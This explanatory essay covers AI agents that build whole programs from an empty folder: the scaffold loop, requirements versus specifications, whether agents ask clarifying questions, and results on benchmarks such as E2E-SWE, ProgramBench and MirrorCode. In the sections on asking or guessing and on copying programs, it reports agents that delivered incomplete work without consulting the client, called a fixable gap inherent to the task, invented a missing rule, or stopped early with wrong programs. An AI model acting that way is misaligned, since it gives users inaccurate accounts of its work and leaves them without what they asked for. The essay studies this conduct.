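# AI agents that build whole programs: what it takes, and how to verify the result

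## How an AI agent builds software

An AI software-development agent is a computer program that writes other programs. It combines a language model, which takes in text and produces text, with software that lets the model create files, run commands and read the results. A person writes a problem statement describing what they want in everyday language, and the agent works without further help until it has a result to deliver. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

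The most ambitious use of such an agent is to have it build a working program from an empty folder, with no person writing or steering the code. This raises the questions of whether an agent can do this and how anyone would know that the program works when the agent reports that it does.

### One small task, step by step

A language model on its own answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can write a request to run a command but cannot run the command itself. The scaffold is a program that makes up for these limits by sending text to the model, carrying out the model's requests, sending back the results, and repeating. Many people call it a "harness" instead. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes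 that usage varies and that the difference matters mostly to people who train models. Anthropic's engineering guidance treats the words as synonyms.

Suppose a folder contains a file of temperature readings, and someone asks an agent to write a program that prints the average temperature in Fahrenheit. The run below is invented, but it follows the mechanics that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's agent.

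The scaffold first assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the model. The prompt begins with general instructions, a list of tools the model may use (one for running commands, one for keeping a written plan, perhaps one for searching the web), a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the name of its current folder. The user's request comes last and is often the shortest part. The model then replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool.

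Here the model's first reply is a plan to read the file, average the readings, convert the result and print it. The scaffold records the plan and calls the model again. In its second reply, the model requests to create a file containing a dozen lines of code, and in its third, to run that file. The scaffold runs it, and the program crashes with an error message saying that it cannot turn the text "temp_c" into a number. The scaffold appends the message to the prompt and calls the model again. The code had treated the column heading, "temp_c", as the first reading, so the model changes one line to skip the heading. In the next reply it runs the program again, and the output is 61.7. The model then ends the loop with a message that contains no tool request and says that the program is finished and the average is 61.7 degrees.

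The first draft crashed, but the error output went into the next prompt, and the next draft was better. An agent that can run its own code recovers from many mistakes this way, which is the main difference between it and a model that writes code once and stops.

The ending deserves more suspicion. The loop stops when the model stops requesting tools, and nothing else has to be true. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the stopping rule as the model's own judgement that it has completed the task or needs more information, and describes the agent as handing back "something it believes works". Suppose the code had multiplied by 5/9 where it should have multiplied by 9/5. It would have run without a crash and printed 41.2, a perfectly plausible temperature, and the agent could have signed off in the same words. Anthropic draws the same line for agents of every kind: one that books flights may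 report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. (A run can also end from outside, when it reaches a limit that the user has set on turns or spending. Then there may be no closing message at all.)

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send the whole conversation each time, including the request, every command and every output. This record grows with each step. Codex keeps the old text unchanged at the front so that the model's servers can reuse earlier computation, but this doesn't make the record shorter. The record can't grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, input and output combined. Its size is measured in tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words.

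An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can approach the limit, though a temperature script never comes near it. The usual remedy is compaction, where the scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. That is a hazard for a long build, because the early instructions are usually the problem statement. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that the scaffold adds to every request.

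### Repositories, tests and pull requests

Developers keep software of any size in a repository. GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, defines a repository in *About repositories* as a place for code, other files and each file's revision history. The history lets anyone see what changed and go back to an earlier version.

Most repositories also contain tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that checks another piece of code. A unit test for the temperature program might call the conversion function with 100 and report a failure unless the answer is 212. The 5/9 slip would fail that test. A mature project has hundreds or thousands of tests, and developers rerun them after each change to see whether it broke anything that used to work.

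Developers normally change a shared project by opening a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of edits into the main version. Colleagues read the edits, comment on particular lines, and accept the proposal or send it back. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists catching bugs before they reach the main version as one of the purposes of pull requests. An agent can also open a pull request, and a person can then read its edits.

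Anthropic gives a worked example of a more typical job. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", which is one file in a repository. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and reruns the tests. All three now pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug. The session takes four turns, where a turn is one pass through the loop. Before the agent began, somebody had already chosen the language, divided the code into files, and written tests that defined success.

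### Four levels of task

"AI can write code" can refer to tasks of very different sizes, and it helps to separate four of them. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly groups earlier benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for comparing models) by what the model has to return.

The smallest task is completing a function. The model receives the function's name, its inputs and a sentence or two describing what it should do, then writes the body. HumanEval, a benchmark from 2021, consists of problems like this. The answer is often a few lines long, and no other code depends on how the function works internally.

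The next task is fixing one reported fault. The agent receives an existing repository and a complaint about it, has to find the code responsible, and returns a patch (a set of changed lines). Much of this work is reading code. SWE-bench, for several years the most-cited test of coding agents, draws its tasks from real complaints on GitHub.

Adding a feature is harder, because the agent must make the program do something new in a way that fits the rest of it. This involves design choices, though the agent can usually copy a pattern from the surrounding code.

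When a program is built from an empty folder, there is no existing code to follow. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) list what a human programmer decides before writing any code: which language and build system to use, how to organise the code, which data structures should represent the program's main concepts, and how to detect and communicate errors. They argue that these decisions shape the code "far more profoundly than any individual code change". Whoever writes later files works within these early decisions, even if they were bad.

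A program's architecture is its division into parts, and its interfaces are the agreed forms in which those parts pass information to one another. If the part that stores appointments sends dates as text and the part that displays them accepts only numbers, the program will fail even if each part has no faults of its own. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difficulty of whole-program work to getting components to work together while satisfying many requirements at once.

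The way a function reports errors can limit which inputs it accepts and make it harder to change later. The survey *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) describes a short function that reads a piece of text and returns the number written there, or -1 if the text is not a valid number. This convention is common and convenient, but it means the function can never accept negative numbers, since nobody could tell a real -1 from a failure. A developer who later needs negative numbers must change the function and every piece of code that checks its result for -1.

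An agent must also make its program installable. A program that runs in the folder where the agent built it may not run anywhere else, because it relies on some leftover file or setting. To test for this, Ding and colleagues require agents to supply an installation script along with the code. The graders copy both to a fresh environment and run the script before testing the program. Lu and colleagues add other tasks that existing projects have already dealt with, such as organizing folders, managing dependencies between files, and setting up the configuration that turns source code into something a computer can run.

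None of these decisions is especially hard on its own, but the agent makes them early, when it knows least about the program, and they are hard to reverse. Consistent with this, Ding and colleagues found that eleven of the thirteen models they studied typically did their longest stretch of reasoning within the first twelve turns, although runs went on for dozens or hundreds. They attribute this to the agent having the full specification from the start and no existing code to explore, so it plans early and spends the remaining turns implementing, testing and revising. Lu and colleagues, testing agents with models from 2025, also found that runs were long, with an average of 138 turns and 4.81 million tokens per problem on a set that mixed empty-folder tasks with half-built projects.

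### From automatic programming to whole programs

People have tried to automate programming since the 1950s, when "automatic programming" meant assemblers and compilers, the tools that translate code a person can read into instructions a machine can execute. Rich and Waters remark that nobody would use the term for them today. By the late 1960s researchers wanted the machine to find the algorithm as well. Waldinger and Lee (1969), in *PROW*, presented a system that took a description of the desired program in formal logic, used automated theorem proving to construct an algorithm, and wrote it out in the programming language LISP. They wrote that its programs were free from logical errors and needed no debugging. Manna and Waldinger (1979), in *Synthesis*, described a system that derived programs by repeatedly transforming a statement of what they should do, which gave no hint of how to do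 it. Both systems needed somebody to write the formal statement, and any mistake in it would end up in the program.

In *Imprecise Program Specification* (1975), Balzer hoped to let non-programmers describe their problem in their own terms, preferably in ordinary language. The design had four phases: acquire the problem, turn it into a process, check with the user that the process is the one they wanted, and write the code. Balzer assumed that the coding phase would produce only correct code, but concluded that testing would still be necessary because the problem might have been misunderstood in the earlier phases. Rich and Waters were more sceptical of automatic programming. They made fun of what they called the "cocktail party" version, in which a user writes a brief requirement and an efficient program comes out, and they judged conversation in natural language "far beyond the current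 abilities of artificial intelligence". That judgement is now out of date, but their other objection, that a brief requirement is always incomplete, still holds.

The approach that worked used language models. From 2021, tools such as GitHub Copilot suggested completions for the line or function a programmer was typing. Agents that fix bugs followed in 2024. One of them, Devin, raised the best score on SWE-bench from 1.96 to 13.86 percent, according to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review of 2025; by the end of that year, agents routinely solved more than 80 percent of the same tasks. Claude Code appeared in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex.

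Researchers then began testing agents on whole programs. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues asked nine models to rebuild 200 existing programs, and no model fully reproduced any of them. By October, Ding and colleagues had reported a best score of 67.7 percent on 186 whole-program tasks of their own. Better models explain only part of that gap. Ding and colleagues stated every tested behaviour in advance or left it to standard convention, while the agents in the earlier experiment had to discover much of it by running the original program and observing it.

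## Problem statements, requirements and specifications

Few people who ask for a program describe every behaviour in advance. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed programming tasks from records of developers working with agents. In 87.6 percent of the tasks, the developer added, clarified or revised requirements after the opening message. An agent that works alone from the opening message therefore has to fill in missing details. A program can meet its specification without meeting the requirement, so it helps to distinguish the two terms, which many people use interchangeably.

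### Three definitions and a formula

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the standard account in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They separate the machine, meaning the computer system that someone is going to build, from the environment, meaning the part of the real world that the project concerns. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for a software course, reproduces their definitions. In plainer words:

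- A requirement is something the customer wants to be true of the environment because of the machine.
- Domain knowledge is what is true of the environment with or without the machine. In practice, much of it is assumption.
- A specification is also something the customer wants to be true, but programmers can implement it directly, and its purpose is to help satisfy the requirement.

Some events happen only in the environment, such as a patient walking down a corridor, while others involve the machine, such as a receptionist typing in a name. The machine can observe and influence only the events it takes part in, so a specification has to describe only those. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a specification as a restricted form of requirement, with enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

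Zave and Jackson connect the three with a condition:

$$K, S \vdash R$$

K is the domain knowledge, S the specification and R the requirement. The symbol means that R follows logically from K and S together. If it does, a program that satisfies S will bring about R wherever K is true. K and S must also be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction. Zave has written that this framework lets us determine exactly what it means to complete requirements work successfully.

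The problem statement that an agent receives usually contains scraps of R, K and S, mixed together and with pieces missing.

### A clinic with six rooms

Suppose a clinic manager writes to an agent: "We have six treatment rooms and we keep sending two patients to the same one. Build us something that books them."

The requirement is that staff never send two patients to one room at the same time. Nobody can implement this directly, since the program can't see patients or lock doors. It can only accept or refuse the bookings that receptionists enter. So the specification is that the program refuses any booking that overlaps with an accepted booking for the same room. Two bookings overlap if each starts before the other ends. (A booking that ends at 10:30 therefore doesn't clash with one that starts at 10:30.)

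Meeting the specification ensures that the requirement is met only if two assumptions about the clinic hold. The first is that staff follow the schedule, sending a patient to a room only during that patient's accepted booking. The second is that the clocks agree, so 10:15 is the same moment for the program and for everyone in the building.

Suppose staff sent two patients to Room 3 at 10:15. Since staff follow the schedule, both patients had accepted bookings for Room 3 that included 10:15. Since the clocks agree, both bookings covered the same moment, so they overlapped. But the program would have refused whichever booking was requested second. The supposition therefore contradicts the assumptions and the specification, which together entail the requirement.

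The code may still break the specification. For example, a program might compare only the starting times, and so accept bookings for 10:00 to 11:00 and 10:30 to 11:30 in the same room. A less obvious mistake shows up when two receptionists save overlapping bookings for the same room at the same instant. The program compares each booking with the schedule before it has stored the other, finds no clash, and accepts both.

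The specification may also fail to capture the requirement. If the agent had written the overlap rule only for new bookings, a receptionist could move a 9:00 appointment to 10:00, when another patient already has the room. The program would still be correct, because correctness is relative to the specification, which doesn't cover moved appointments.

An assumption about the clinic may also be false. If an appointment runs twenty minutes over, the next patient arrives at an occupied room. The clinic then still has the problem it bought the program to solve, even though the code satisfies the specification and the logic is valid.

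Testing the program against the specification can expose only the coding mistakes. The manager, who may never have read code, could notice the gap about moved appointments by reading the specification. Someone has to know the clinic or watch it to learn that appointments run over. Assumptions can also become false later, for instance if the clinic opens a branch in another time zone and nobody changes the program.

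Agents make mistakes of this kind on real products. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Mercor, had eight models each build three copies of each of twelve business applications, starting from an empty folder. In 16 of the 24 copies of Calendly, a service for booking appointments, two people could book the same slot. Eighteen of the copies offered appointments during the hour that doesn't exist on the day the clocks go forward.

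The task description required slots that were correct across time zones and daylight-saving changes, with no double-booking, so in these cases the code broke a specification. Chauhan and colleagues point out that a mature repository already contains decisions about time zones, which values must be unique, and how to respond to errors. An agent that edits the repository inherits those decisions, while one that starts from an empty folder has to infer them. The builds passed 79 percent of the tests on logging in and 43 percent of those on time rules. The clinic manager's two sentences leave even more to infer, because they don't mention time zones or whether two patients with the same name and birthday are one patient.

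### Is a detailed specification already a program?

The obvious remedy is to write everything down before the agent starts. Many programmers think this defeats the purpose. Gabriella Gonzalez made the case in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent reliably produces the program its user wants only if the specification settles every choice the user cares about.
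2. In real software there are a great many such choices.
3. Settling them all without ambiguity takes the precision of a programming language, even if the words are English.
4. Writing with that precision is the hard part of programming, so the user has done the work anyway and saved nothing.

Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, an OpenAI project for managing coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for it and invited users to have an agent build it in any programming language. The specification lists database fields, gives a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed job, and in places is code. Even so, when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs and made no progress on a simple sample task. Gonzalez adds that YAML, a widely used data format, has an extremely detailed specification and a test suite, but most programs that read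 YAML still don't fully conform to the specification.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Symphony specification is, by Gonzalez's own count, one-sixth as long as the program OpenAI supplied with it, which suggests that it took less work to write, although length is a poor measure of effort. The YAML case shows that programmers often fail to follow detailed specifications, but not that the specifications were as hard to write as the code.

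The claim that users care about so many choices deserves the most scrutiny. In a reply called *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Hillel Wayne observes that every specification has a set of programs that satisfy it, and that a more precise specification has a smaller set. Wayne calls a specification sufficient if its author would be content with any reasonable program in the set, which can be true while the set still contains many programs. The clinic manager, for example, doesn't care how the program stores its bookings or in what order it compares them.

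Convention can also settle choices that matter. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, had a language model write a specification for a coding agent in only 926 words. Claude Code built the agent from this document, and the new agent then built another working agent from the same document. It probably helped that coding agents are a familiar kind of program, so a model can fill many gaps the way other programmers have. A model can't fill gaps about one particular clinic's practices this way, because those practices are not in its training data.

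How much a specification can leave out also depends on what the program does. Suppose the clinic wants the program to assign 200 appointments to its six rooms automatically, with limits on when each patient can come and what equipment each treatment needs. It takes a few lines to state these conditions and a short loop to check a finished timetable against them. Finding such a timetable may take an elaborate search, which doesn't belong in the specification. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* similarly points out that much of the complexity in real code comes from clever ways of making it fast, whereas a good specification can just state how fast the program must be. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, the user describes the records they want, and the database system determines how to find them.

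Even a short specification is easy to get wrong. If the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

In other cases there is much less to save. The usual definition of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, is short, but it is also nearly a program, though a slow one. Checking one answer is also different from showing that a program always gives right answers. In a forum thread on *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, one participant notes that showing that a prime-number generator always produces primes is probably harder than producing them. The same participant cites JavaScript, whose specification is so detailed that at least two projects try to derive a running interpreter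 from it.

Lists of arbitrary rules shrink the least when written as a specification instead of code. If the clinic charges for late cancellations except when the patient is under 16, was referred that week, or cancelled because of illness, the specification and the code both need every exception. A lot of business software consists of rules like this. For that part of a program, Gonzalez is about right, and an agent mainly saves the user work on storage, screens, speed and everything else where any sensible choice will do.

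### Deciding what to build

Even when an agent writes the code, someone has to find out what the program should do, such as which cancellation rules it should apply. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in "No Silver Bullet" (1986) that deciding precisely what to build is the hardest single part of building software. He distinguished the essential difficulty of working out a program's concepts and how they fit together from the accidental difficulty of expressing them in code. He calculated that removing all the accidental work would make programmers ten times as productive only if that work took up more than nine-tenths of their effort.

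*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, and a second model plays a client who knows the complete requirements. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 6 percent of the tasks when it had no contact with the client, 49 percent when it could question the client before coding, and 75 percent when it instead had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 5, 39 and 71 percent.

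Luna's success rate was 69 percentage points higher when it knew what the client wanted, but it still failed 25 percent of the tasks with complete requirements. Brooks would have predicted roughly this result. The 6 percent is somewhat unfair to the agent, however, because the tests depended on some of the missing details, such as how to start the program and what form its output should take. A human client might have accepted a reasonable guess.

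A good reply to Brooks is that producing code faster also makes it easier to decide what to build. Brooks himself thought that clients usually don't know what they want until they have tried a version of it, and he recommended building prototypes for that reason. If an agent can build a working version in an afternoon, the clinic manager can try three and reject two. But this only works if somebody looks at the versions. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* describes how human teams used to discover missing requirements through friction, such as when a reviewer noticed an unusual case or a tester found a path that nobody had described. An agent working alone has no such colleagues, so it has to notice for itself that something is missing and decide whether to ask.

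### Whether agents ask or guess

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking questions helps agents fix vaguely described faults, using 500 reported faults from SWE-bench. A model rewrote each report as a vaguer summary for the agent, and another model played the user, using the original report to answer the agent's questions. Every agent solved more tasks when its instructions required it to ask questions than when it had only the summary. Claude Sonnet 4, when required to ask, reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with the full reports.

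In a separate experiment, the agents received either a full report or a summary at random and could choose whether to ask questions. The ideal agent would ask about all the summaries and none of the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44 percent of the summaries when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, and still failed to ask about 18 percent when told that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything under any instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, when moderately encouraged to ask, did so for about 95 percent of the full reports.

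Sonnet also asked better questions. It searched the code first and asked only about what it could not find, so it got nearly as much information from about four questions as Qwen did from six. These models are now old, and a fault report in an existing repository is an easy case because a lot of the missing information is in the code. One remedy is to make detecting missing information a separate job. *Ask or Assume* reports that a system built this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 69.4 percent of vague SWE-bench tasks, significantly more than a single agent did.

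In the Upwork tasks there was little code to search. Agents were told to clarify important details before coding and could ask as many questions as they liked. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 percent of the tasks. After the questioning ended, Li and colleagues tested whether agents had understood the answers by giving a separate copy of each agent 512 questions about the requirements. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the request, agents described it wrongly 2.8 to 6.4 percent of the time, depending on the model. For 6.1 to 7.8 percent of all requirements, the agent could correctly explain what the client wanted, but its code failed the tests.

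*$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a real commission. The agent has to build a customer-service agent for a business such as an airline or a bank. It receives records a business might hold, including handbooks, email threads, spreadsheets and recorded calls. On some tasks it can also, if it chooses, question a simulated client who knows 20 to 25 requirements that are not in the records. Simulated customers then use the finished product. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, built products that handled 23.9 percent of the conversations properly. A reference version scored 82.2 percent, but the expert who made it knew all the rules in advance, so an ordinary developer would presumably have scored lower.

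The agents rarely consulted the client. Messages to the client made up 0.3 percent of their tool use, and they asked at most four questions before delivering. One agent wrote its questions in a planning file and never sent them. Another searched three times for a memo containing a minimum funding amount, described the gap as "inherent to the task", and delivered without the amount. The client would have supplied the figure, $2,500, if asked. A third agent invented a missing rule and built the product around it.

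On the tasks with a client, agents that asked the most questions scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.16 for those that asked none. Some of that difference may come from the agents' thoroughness. Every question that Shi and colleagues observed came after an agent found a contradiction or a dead end in the records, and an agent that read more would find more of these. On the largest set of banking records, agents opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest.

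The three experiments suggest that recent agents can ask useful questions when their instructions make asking a separate step, and mostly guess when asking is optional. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the instruction is easy to add.

### Requirements that arrive late

Asking everything at the start has limits too. In the Upwork conversations, clients revealed on average 69.2 percent of the late requirements during the first quarter of the exchange and the rest later. The clinic, for example, may discover only after a month that it needs to reserve a room for emergencies.

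Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) explains why late changes might be especially hard. Naur held that programming mainly produces a theory in the programmers' minds. This theory lets them explain how each part of the program relates to the world, say why it is the way it is, and see how to fit in a new demand. Naur thought that code and documentation can't fully convey the theory. He described a team that took over a compiler with complete documentation and advice from its makers, but still proposed extensions that ignored facilities already in its design. In his view, a program is effectively dead once the people who hold its theory leave, even if it still runs.

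If building a new program takes little work, the owner may not need the old theory, provided the specification contains everything that matters. The owner can change the specification and have an agent rebuild the program, much as Monperrus's agent rebuilt itself from 926 words. But if the clinic's first program handled some oddity because a receptionist had once mentioned it, and nobody wrote it down, the rebuilt program will probably not handle it. Naur could also ask who would know why each sentence was in the specification.

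Another reply is that the agent might hold the theory itself, at least during one long session in which it has read every message and written every line. The evidence so far is discouraging. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) took 75 tasks from existing benchmarks and gave agents either the full description at once or a conversation with a simulated user. The user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's work, and added requirements one at a time, imitating the terse, exacting developers common in real sessions. On the same tests, Opus 4.8 solved 50.7 percent of tasks with the full description and 26.7 percent in conversation, while GPT-5.5 solved 48.0 and 24.7 percent. Each attempt in conversation cost 2.3 times as much for Opus 4.8 and 3.5 times as much for GPT-5.5.

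Some of the strongest models' opening plans covered over 80 percent of the eventual goals, even though the request was vague. Ordinary coding mistakes made up about a third of the identified causes of failure, and requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented made up roughly another third. About 12 percent were requirements that the simulated user had failed to mention, so the experiment slightly overstates the agents' weakness. Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, designed a benchmark for the same kind of loss in research code. They broke 20 machine-learning papers into 371 components that they could check for in the finished program. Newer models may well do better. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that Meta's researchers reconstructed from real sessions, stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections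 from the user.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten agents on 73 features with precise written specifications. Each feature grew over two to ten stages, and the agents extended their own code without being told whether the earlier stages worked. Across all agents, 62.7 percent of first stages passed, but only 28.5 percent of complete features did. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6 percent of first stages and 49.3 percent of complete features.

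Most of that fall is simple arithmetic. The features had 3.6 stages on average, and if each stage independently had a 62.7 percent chance of success, only about a fifth of the features would have passed every stage. Agents also did much worse after a failure, passing 22.6 percent of the stages that followed one and 70.2 percent of those that followed a success, because they were building on code that was already wrong. They rarely broke earlier behaviour that had worked, but in 94.9 percent of the stages after a failed one, they never noticed the earlier error, although they had written the faulty code in the same session and still had the specification for it.

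## How much of a whole program agents can build

"Building a program" can refer to three different jobs. An agent may be given a complete written specification to implement. It may instead be given a working program, without the source code, and asked to write a new one that behaves the same way. Or it may be given a description of an application and asked to produce something a person can open and use. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which job it refers to. Claude Opus 5 finished 67.7 percent of the tasks in a benchmark that provides written specifications, and 3 percent in one that provides programs to copy.

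### Implementing a complete specification

Ding and colleagues at Meta made E2E-SWE, the benchmark that uses written specifications. Its 186 tasks come from GitHub projects with a median length of 7,360 lines of code. Many of the projects are parsers (programs that break structured text into its parts), developer tools or database software, and slightly more than half are in Python. For each task, an engineer working with a language model wrote new tests, then a specification covering everything the tests check. The median task has 38 tests and a specification of about 17,000 characters, or several printed pages.

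The engineers wrote new tests because a project's own tests often call internal parts of its code. A rewritten program could behave correctly and still fail those tests because its author had divided the code differently. The new tests use only the features that a user of the software would use.

The agent works in an empty folder with no internet connection and has four hours. It never sees the tests, and a task counts as resolved only if all of them pass. Ding and colleagues ran each of thirteen models through the full set of tasks four times. Gemini 3.6 Flash fully resolved 11.7 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 61.2 percent, Claude Fable 5 65.3 percent and Claude Opus 5 67.7 percent. Scores rose quickly within the Claude Opus family, from 22.6 percent for Opus 4.6 to 51.9 percent for Opus 4.8. They didn't test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so the best current agent would probably score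 higher.

Working longer didn't make a model better than other models. Opus 4.6 took more than three times as many turns as GPT-5.6 Sol but resolved about a third as many tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 produced almost as much text as Opus 5 and resolved 43.1 percent of the tasks.

For a given model, though, more reasoning helped up to a point. Ding and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. Both models resolved more tasks with each increase in effort up to the second-highest setting. At the highest setting, Opus 4.8 used considerably more tokens but resolved no more tasks. Only four tasks reached the limit on output length, too few to explain the plateau. The remaining failures may come from errors that more reasoning doesn't fix, such as a misreading that the model never reconsiders, but the experiment can't establish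 that.

An agent may also fail a task because a test is unfair. Audits of older benchmarks had found many tests that rejected good code, and the risk is greater for whole programs because one unfair test among dozens is enough to fail the program. Ding and colleagues therefore had language models compare every test with the specification, ran agents on the tasks, examined the failures, and repaired unfair tasks. To check for remaining problems, they had Claude Opus 5 review each failure in 744 attempts by four models. It attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 attempts. Ignoring those failures would have turned 16 attempts, or 2.2 percent, into successes.

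So unfair tests explain few of the best model's failures, which made up a third of the tasks. But the audit has weaknesses. Its judge was one of the four models under examination. Ding and colleagues warn that the judge may have wrongly called some tests unfair because it missed that a required behaviour follows from several separate passages in the specification. The audit also looked only at failures, so it couldn't find tests that were too lenient.

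Results on the older benchmark *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) suggest how much this preparation matters. It has 104 Python libraries, with specifications averaging about 18,800 tokens, and it grades solutions with each library's original tests. When Ding and colleagues ran their thirteen models on it, Opus 5 fully resolved 22.1 percent, Fable 5 resolved 19.2 percent, and the others resolved between 7.7 and 14.4 percent. Yet the libraries are mostly smaller than the projects in E2E-SWE, and the models wrote less text for them. Ding and colleagues suggest that missing requirements and overly strict tests make many of the tasks practically impossible. That explanation favours their own benchmark, but it is hard to see why the same models would otherwise do so much worse on smaller programs.

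### Copying an existing program

In ProgramBench, the agent receives a program's user documentation and its executable, the compiled file that a computer can run but a person can't easily read. It must write source code, in any language, that reproduces the program's behaviour. The agent may run the original as often as it likes, but file permissions prevent it from reading the executable's contents, and it has no internet access.

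Working from a reference program is easier in one respect than working from a specification. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) points out that an agent with a reference program can run it and its own version on any input and compare the results, while an agent with only a specification can check its work only against the text. But it is hard to know which inputs to try. An agent that never gives the original an empty file won't learn how the original handles one, and a hidden test may check that.

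Yang and colleagues chose 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines and the largest has 2.7 million. To make the tests, they had another agent run each original program with many inputs and record what the program did. They threw out tests that the original didn't pass every time and tests that a dummy program could pass. That left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

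When Yang and colleagues' benchmark appeared in May 2026, none of nine models fully resolved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the programs. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, now keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark. On November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 38 of the 200 programs fully resolved, or 19 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 37. Vals AI uses the same simple scaffold and the same limits of 1,000 steps and six hours, so most of the improvement must come from the models. The improvement was sudden across successive Opus models, with Opus 4.7 resolving no programs, Opus 4.8 two, Opus 5 six, and Opus 5.5 thirty-seven.

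Few other models have made that jump. GPT-6 Astra resolved 11 programs, and 33 of the 67 models on the leaderboard resolved none. Astra averaged $11.57 and 27 minutes per program, compared with $46.82 and just over two hours for Fable 5.2.

MirrorCode also has agents copy programs, but gives them far more time and money. The research institute Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and compression tools. A copy must exactly match the original's output on a set of tests, some of which the agent never sees. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

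In the best-known result, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit that biologists use for evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The test they failed checks an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates.

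This is the same model that couldn't finish a single program in ProgramBench. Part of the difference is selection, since Epoch AI chose gotree as an example of a success. Part may be effort: Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program in ProgramBench and about 66 times as much on gotree. ProgramBench's limits didn't force it to spend so little. Across all nine models, agents handed in their work voluntarily in 98.1 percent of runs. Many evidently stopped with hours left and a program that was still wrong.

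Epoch AI says MirrorCode is not fully solved. The MirrorCode leaderboard now leaves out the smallest programs, and agents must write each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and Ada. Ada is much less common, so models have been trained on less of it. Agents get three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt.

### Whether the models are remembering

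The programs in all these benchmarks are public, and the models' training data probably includes their source code. An agent that rebuilds SQLite may be partly reproducing code from its training data. If so, its score would be a poor guide to how well it would build a program that doesn't exist yet.

Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation can't be the main reason they succeeded. Epoch AI concedes that it may still have helped.

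Ding and colleagues measured copying by cutting each agent's code into overlapping runs of twelve tokens and counting how many also occur in the original project. Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had between 24 and 30 tasks where more than half of the code matched. In the most extreme cases, about 98 percent matched. Eight of the thirteen models had no task where more than half matched. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, came third overall, so a high score does not require verbatim recall.

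Remembering the original code didn't help much either. Fable 5 did slightly worse on the tasks where its code closely matched the original, while Opus 5 did 9.6 percentage points better on them. Even if memory caused that whole difference, it would account for only about 1.3 points of Opus 5's overall score, because only 25 of the 186 tasks had such a close match. This method can't detect an agent that remembers how a project works and reproduces it with different code.

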